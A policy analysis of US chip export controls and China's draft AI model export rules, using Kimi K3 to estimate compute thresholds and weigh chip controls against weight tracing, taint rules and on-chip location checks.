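### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold corresponds to

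12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

ChinaTalk gives the same figure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a rounder figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. The number is the same for both chips because they have the same TPP. NVIDIA's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes only about 330 B200s to reach the threshold.

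Using advertised speeds can make the calculation wrong by a factor of two. NVIDIA often quotes a speed that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers it processes because they are zeros. TPP ignores this shortcut, so anyone who used the larger figure would wrongly conclude that about 380 H100s were enough to require a licence.

The threshold is low compared with earlier policy. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That limit is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

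It is also far below what a leading laboratory needs. If 760 H100s ran day and night at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate for training, they would perform

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

operations in a year, where 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese laboratory therefore can't rent enough at one unlicensed data centre to train a frontier model. It could rent 700 H100s at each of several data centres, but if it connected them to work as one system, BIS would treat them as "linked data centres" and add up their computing.

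Fine-tuning can stay under the limit. Harvey used about 150 B300 chips for its legal model. Each has a TPP of roughly 54,000, because the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit operations, so together they come to about 8 million TPP. A Chinese company could rent that many in a Japanese data centre for two months and adapt an existing model without anyone needing a licence, provided other Chinese customers didn't take the data centre over the limit.

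ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of the computing in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In its model, each tenth of that rented computing that the rule stops would leave the growth of China's frontier computing a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative, and the largest unknown is how much the rule will stop. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

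### China's draft controls on models

In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of technologies that cannot be exported without permission. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 relate to AI. They include core technologies behind models trained on important Chinese data, AI agents for national defence and other sensitive settings, chip designs and computing clusters.

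The draft also covers models that meet technical thresholds: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Shivam does not specify whether a model must meet all three or only one, which greatly affects how many models need permission. The commerce ministry describes the controls as targeted and limited, which fits a test that requires all three slightly better, but a ministry could also describe a broader rule that way.

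A model's training operations and number of weights stay the same unless someone modifies the model, but its ranking can fall within weeks as competitors release new models. A laboratory could therefore wait until its model drops to eleventh place before sending the weights abroad. Officials would also have to choose a leaderboard, since a model can rank fifth for coding and thirtieth for medical questions.

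China's draft controls would not cover hosted services, so foreign customers could keep using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface without the developer needing a licence. The June directive to Anthropic, by contrast, restricted access to models whose weights never left the company. China's draft would also cover future open releases, whereas the Diffusion Rule did not control published weights. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models, so exempting future open releases would have left out most of what they send abroad.

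The draft still appears to treat open releases leniently. Weights that are already public would be exempt, according to an analysis that Shivam cites. For new open-source technology, the commerce ministry promised a faster process with immediate clearance once a developer files. If clearance is automatic, officials would mainly get a record of releases, but if they can refuse or delay a filing, they could hold back a model like the next Kimi or Qwen. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear how the process would work in practice and warned that it could delay or prevent Chinese companies' deals with foreign cloud providers.

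The draft was open for comments until 15 November. The ministries could then adopt, change or drop it, so the published thresholds might not be final.

### Would the draft cover Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, above the two-trillion threshold. If meeting one threshold is enough, the draft covers a model like K3 on size alone.

If all three are necessary, K3 might escape. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula that gave Halden-8B's training computation counts only the weights used for each fragment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that K3 uses 100 billion of its weights at a time and that Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion fragments. The total would be

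6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵

operations, or about a quarter of the threshold. With 100 billion weights in use, Moonshot would have needed about 170 trillion fragments to reach 10²⁶. A very large model can therefore fall well short on computation.

In either case, the draft would change little for people who already have K3. Moonshot has published the weights, so the exemption for public weights should cover them, and companies such as Harvey hold their own copies. Moonshot could sell hosted access to a later version abroad without permission, but might have to file before publishing that version's weights or sending them to an American cloud company.

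A model's size is also fairly easy to change. A developer could prune a model from 2.1 trillion weights to 1.9 trillion with little loss of ability. If the original needed a licence only because of its size, the smaller version would not need one unless the final rules also covered derivatives.

The unnamed model with three trillion weights that Humain promised for December exceeds the draft's size threshold and may be an early test of the rules. If the model is Chinese and its weights are to run on Saudi machines, the transfer could need Beijing's permission if the rules take effect first.

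## Can chip controls and weight tracing fill each other's gaps?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and by the next day other people had uploaded compressed copies. A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection can download the files, which take up about 1.5 terabytes, in about 20 minutes, and Moonshot still has its own copy. But someone has to manufacture and ship the chips needed to run them.

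| | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | A few designers, led by NVIDIA, and even fewer factories | Anyone who trains a model or modifies a published one |
| What copying takes | A chip factory | A large enough disk |
| Can an inspector count them? | Yes, with access to the building | No, because private copies leave no trace |
| What a control can prevent | Large training runs and very large services | Use of a particular model by suppliers who open their files |
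| Usual ways round it | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad | Private servers, disguise, distillation |

Scher and Thiergart recommend watching the chip supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Chip controls mostly apply before a model exists or when someone wants to run it for a great many people. Weight tracing applies after copies have spread, and it covers one product at a time.

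### How many chips does Kimi K3 need?

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they occupy

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes, the figure that Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* also gives. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 of them. The model needs further memory for every conversation it is handling. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimates that running it at a useful speed takes 12 to 16 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, and costs 100 to 200 million yen, or roughly a million dollars. Few individuals can afford that, but many companies can.

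The American threshold for rented computing is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and sixteen H200s come to about 2% of that. The threshold also applies only to computing for companies from China and the other listed countries. Chip controls at this level can't stop a single deployment of K3, and a threshold ten times lower couldn't either.

Training K3 took far more. According to Moonshot's model card, the model uses 104 billion of its weights for each text fragment. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained on or the number and type of chips it used, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from Tencent's technology news service. If K3 was trained on 40 trillion fragments, the run took about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Finishing it in three months would take about 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. An authority that tracks chips has a fair chance of noticing 8,000 of them in one project,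 but almost no chance of noticing 16.

Serving the public falls somewhere in between. Each fragment takes about two operations per active weight, so an H100 working at 10% of its top speed could process

989 × 10¹² × 0.1 / (2 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 475 fragments a second

The 10% is a guess, since the figure depends on the software and on how many people are using the model at once. At that speed, 760 chips would process about 31 billion fragments a day. If an ordinary chat user uses 10,000 fragments a day, the cluster could serve about three million people, or fewer in practice because demand has peaks. A programmer whose coding agent keeps rereading a large project might use 10 million a day, and the cluster could serve only about 3,000 such programmers. The threshold would therefore allow a fairly large chat service but severely limit a business selling agents.

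Moonshot has run into such limits itself. Three days after K3's launch, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported. Chips from other makers might ease the shortage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a test in which K3 sped up small programs, including parts of its own design, on H200s and on an unnamed competitor's chips. The test doesn't show that the competitor's chips can serve the whole model to customers, so it is thin evidence for the conclusion in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), also published by Yicai, that K3's deployment no longer depends on NVIDIA alone.

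### Can weights show which chips trained them?

Weight tracing could fill a gap in chip controls if an investigator could download K3 and tell from its weights whether Moonshot had used chips it was not allowed to have, but there is no established way to do this. Different chips round the results of long sums slightly differently, and over months of training these differences change the final weights. The random starting values and the order of the data also change them, and the investigator sees only the combined result.

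The file format is also weak evidence of which chips a developer used for training. Moonshot released K3 in a 4-bit format that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can process directly, but a developer can prepare a model for a format on chips that do not support it. In its model card, Moonshot says it chose the format for compatibility with a broad range of hardware.

The question matters because Moonshot's chips are in dispute. In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Moonshot had not responded publicly when *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported the claim. NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed with the allegations, according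 to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Tencent's news service guessed that Moonshot had thousands of chips of the older Hopper generation, or their equivalent, but no large installation of the newer kind, and K3's public weights are consistent with either account.

Purchase records, data-centre logs and versions of the model saved during training would be much better evidence. Weight tracing could then connect a public model to those records. Suppose a data centre in Thailand kept a hash and a fingerprint of each version a customer saved, along with the serial numbers of the chips in use. When a new model appeared in public, an investigator could compare its weights with those saved versions, using the same tests that match a derivative to its base. A match would connect the model to particular chips, even if the developer had renamed it and trained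 it further. The customer could falsify a log that it kept itself, so the entries would need signatures from the hardware.

### Treating models as tainted goods

One way to join the two kinds of control would be to treat a model trained on unlawfully obtained chips as tainted, so that nobody could legally sell or use it. American law already treats chips this way. Under General Prohibition Ten of the export rules, people must not use or finance an item if they know it was involved in a violation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard explains that data centres using certain Chinese-made chips would have to stop until they or the supplier had authorisation. The prohibition does not extend to the results of a chip's calculations.

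A foreign direct product rule comes closer. It brings a foreign-made item under American export law if the item was made with American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, since rescinded, used one to cover some weights trained abroad on such chips, according to Mondaq. It would not have worked as a taint, because it applied whether or not the developer had obtained the chips lawfully. It also exempted published weights, so K3 would have been exempt from the day of its release.

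That leaves the policy statement that BIS (2025) issued in May, which warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence and weapons programmes in China and other listed countries. According to A&O Shearman, a supplier may need a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will train models for a company based in one of those countries and that a model will serve such a purpose. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* breaks this into two questions. The first is whether the training is for a Chinese company, which is a red flag that requires the supplier to look further. The second is whether the supplier knows, or has reason to know, of a military-intelligence or weapons use.

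K3 clearly raises the red flag, since Moonshot is Chinese. The second question is harder, because any army can download a published model, and a court might not treat that as knowledge of a particular military use. Even if it did, the chip supplier would be the one that had broken the rules. The guidance places no restrictions on the finished weights, so Harvey could keep using its copy. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, calls the policy potentially broader than the abandoned control on weights, which is true for data centres but not for people who download a model.

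Congress could write a real taint into law, but two problems would remain. First, it would have to decide whether Harvey Tenet, which Harvey built on K3, is tainted too. If it is, an American law firm could lose a product because of something that happened without its knowledge in a Thai data centre. If it isn't, a little fine-tuning would remove the taint from any model. Second, someone would have to prove that the chips were unlawful. Smuggled GB300s would be a clear case, but in July it was far from clear that a Chinese company broke any American rule by renting chips in Thailand.

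American customs law offers a way to shift the burden of proof. Since 2022, officials have presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. A similar presumption for models would require developers to produce training records, but it could only work where a model needs approval before use, as in government purchasing. For downloaded models, sanctions on the developer are more practical because they would not require anyone to trace every copy. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened such sanctions over distillation.

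### Checks built into chips and data centres

A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2

kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. An operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive early. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the weak point. Anyone who extracts it can answer from a cheap device in Singapore while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese laboratory renting chips in Malaysia would pass.

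Location checks are close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026, the chip industry's association called the act's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, said NVIDIA staff had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final text, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's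 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to signals from every chip. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic visits by auditors can count as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that operators could move chips before an announced visit. That version also limits the department to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, which probably rules out anything still in the laboratory.

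NVIDIA has said it will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are. The technology for locating chips therefore exists, but it is much less certain whether it can withstand a government that wants to cheat.

Chips that enforce rules on their own use are further off. In one family of designs, FlexHEG, a secure processor beside the AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory or decide which other chips it may connect to. The casing destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research.

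A simpler measure is to limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. Suppose 128 H100s have fast links to one another but share a connection to the outside of 10 megabytes a second. This limit would not stop them from running K3, because at the speed assumed earlier they would produce only about a quarter of a megabyte of text a second. But to train a model of K3's size together with another group, they would have to exchange corrections to all 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, the corrections total 5.6 terabytes, which would take six and a half days to send once, and training needs thousands of such exchanges. Developers can compress the corrections or send them less often, so the limit would have to be strict. Scher and Thiergart believe the measure needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors with access to the building.

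Monitoring inference means recording which models a data centre runs and for what purpose. Hosts can already do this for their own models. For a closed model, a government could require that the weights stay at one guarded site, and could monitor that site closely. The 10-megabyte-per-second connection would also help, since copying 1.4 terabytes through it takes about 39 hours. These measures can't cover every copy of an open-weight model, but large services need large clusters, which are hard to hide. A host could compare each set of weights its customers load with a catalogue of fingerprints, ideally in a protected program so that its staff never see the customers' files.

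Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the American rule on rented chips also covers customers who train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. This gives hosts some reason to examine the weights their customers save. Checking who owns a customer does not show where a model goes after training, but a match between the customer's saved weights and a Chinese company's next release would.

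### Does one control reduce the need for the other?

Chip controls could make tracing easier by keeping the number of base models small. If only a dozen organisations can train a large model, an investigator has a dozen candidates to compare with a suspect model. Chip controls also limit what people can do with a model they have already downloaded. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* argues that nobody can offer a frontier model to the public with the weights alone, because running it also takes computing power.

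But chip controls cannot recall a model that is already public, and their effect on new models weakens as training becomes more efficient. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much ability from the same computing as Kimi K2 did. If that is right, 300 chips can now do what took 750 with the older design, while the threshold stays the same. Distillation can get around both chip controls and weight tracing. Corvane could use K3's answers to train a model with eight billion weights, which fits on one ordinary graphics card. No chip rule would affect that card, and comparing weights would not link the small model to K3. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor as saying that you "can't stop software at the border" and have to harden your own defences instead.

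The two controls therefore mostly cover different periods. For models already on Hugging Face, including K3, a hospital or electricity operator depends on tracing and records to know what it is running. Chip controls can still affect who trains models in 2028.

Gomes objects that restrictions drive people towards unmonitored suppliers. He cites a US prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, seven times the rental threshold. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. The smuggling case shows that large-scale evasion is possible, but not how many chips the rules kept out. The survey concerns office bans on chatbots, which are much easier to evade than customs checks.

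The objection is weaker against tracing than against chip controls. A company loses nothing when a buyer learns that its product descends from K3, unless a rule or customer then penalises it. A ban on Chinese models gives that company a reason to disguise the weights or move to a host that doesn't check what its customers run, and both make tracing harder for everyone else. Gomes would pair any restriction with a legal alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. For a small hospital, that could well be cheaper than buying 16 H200s.
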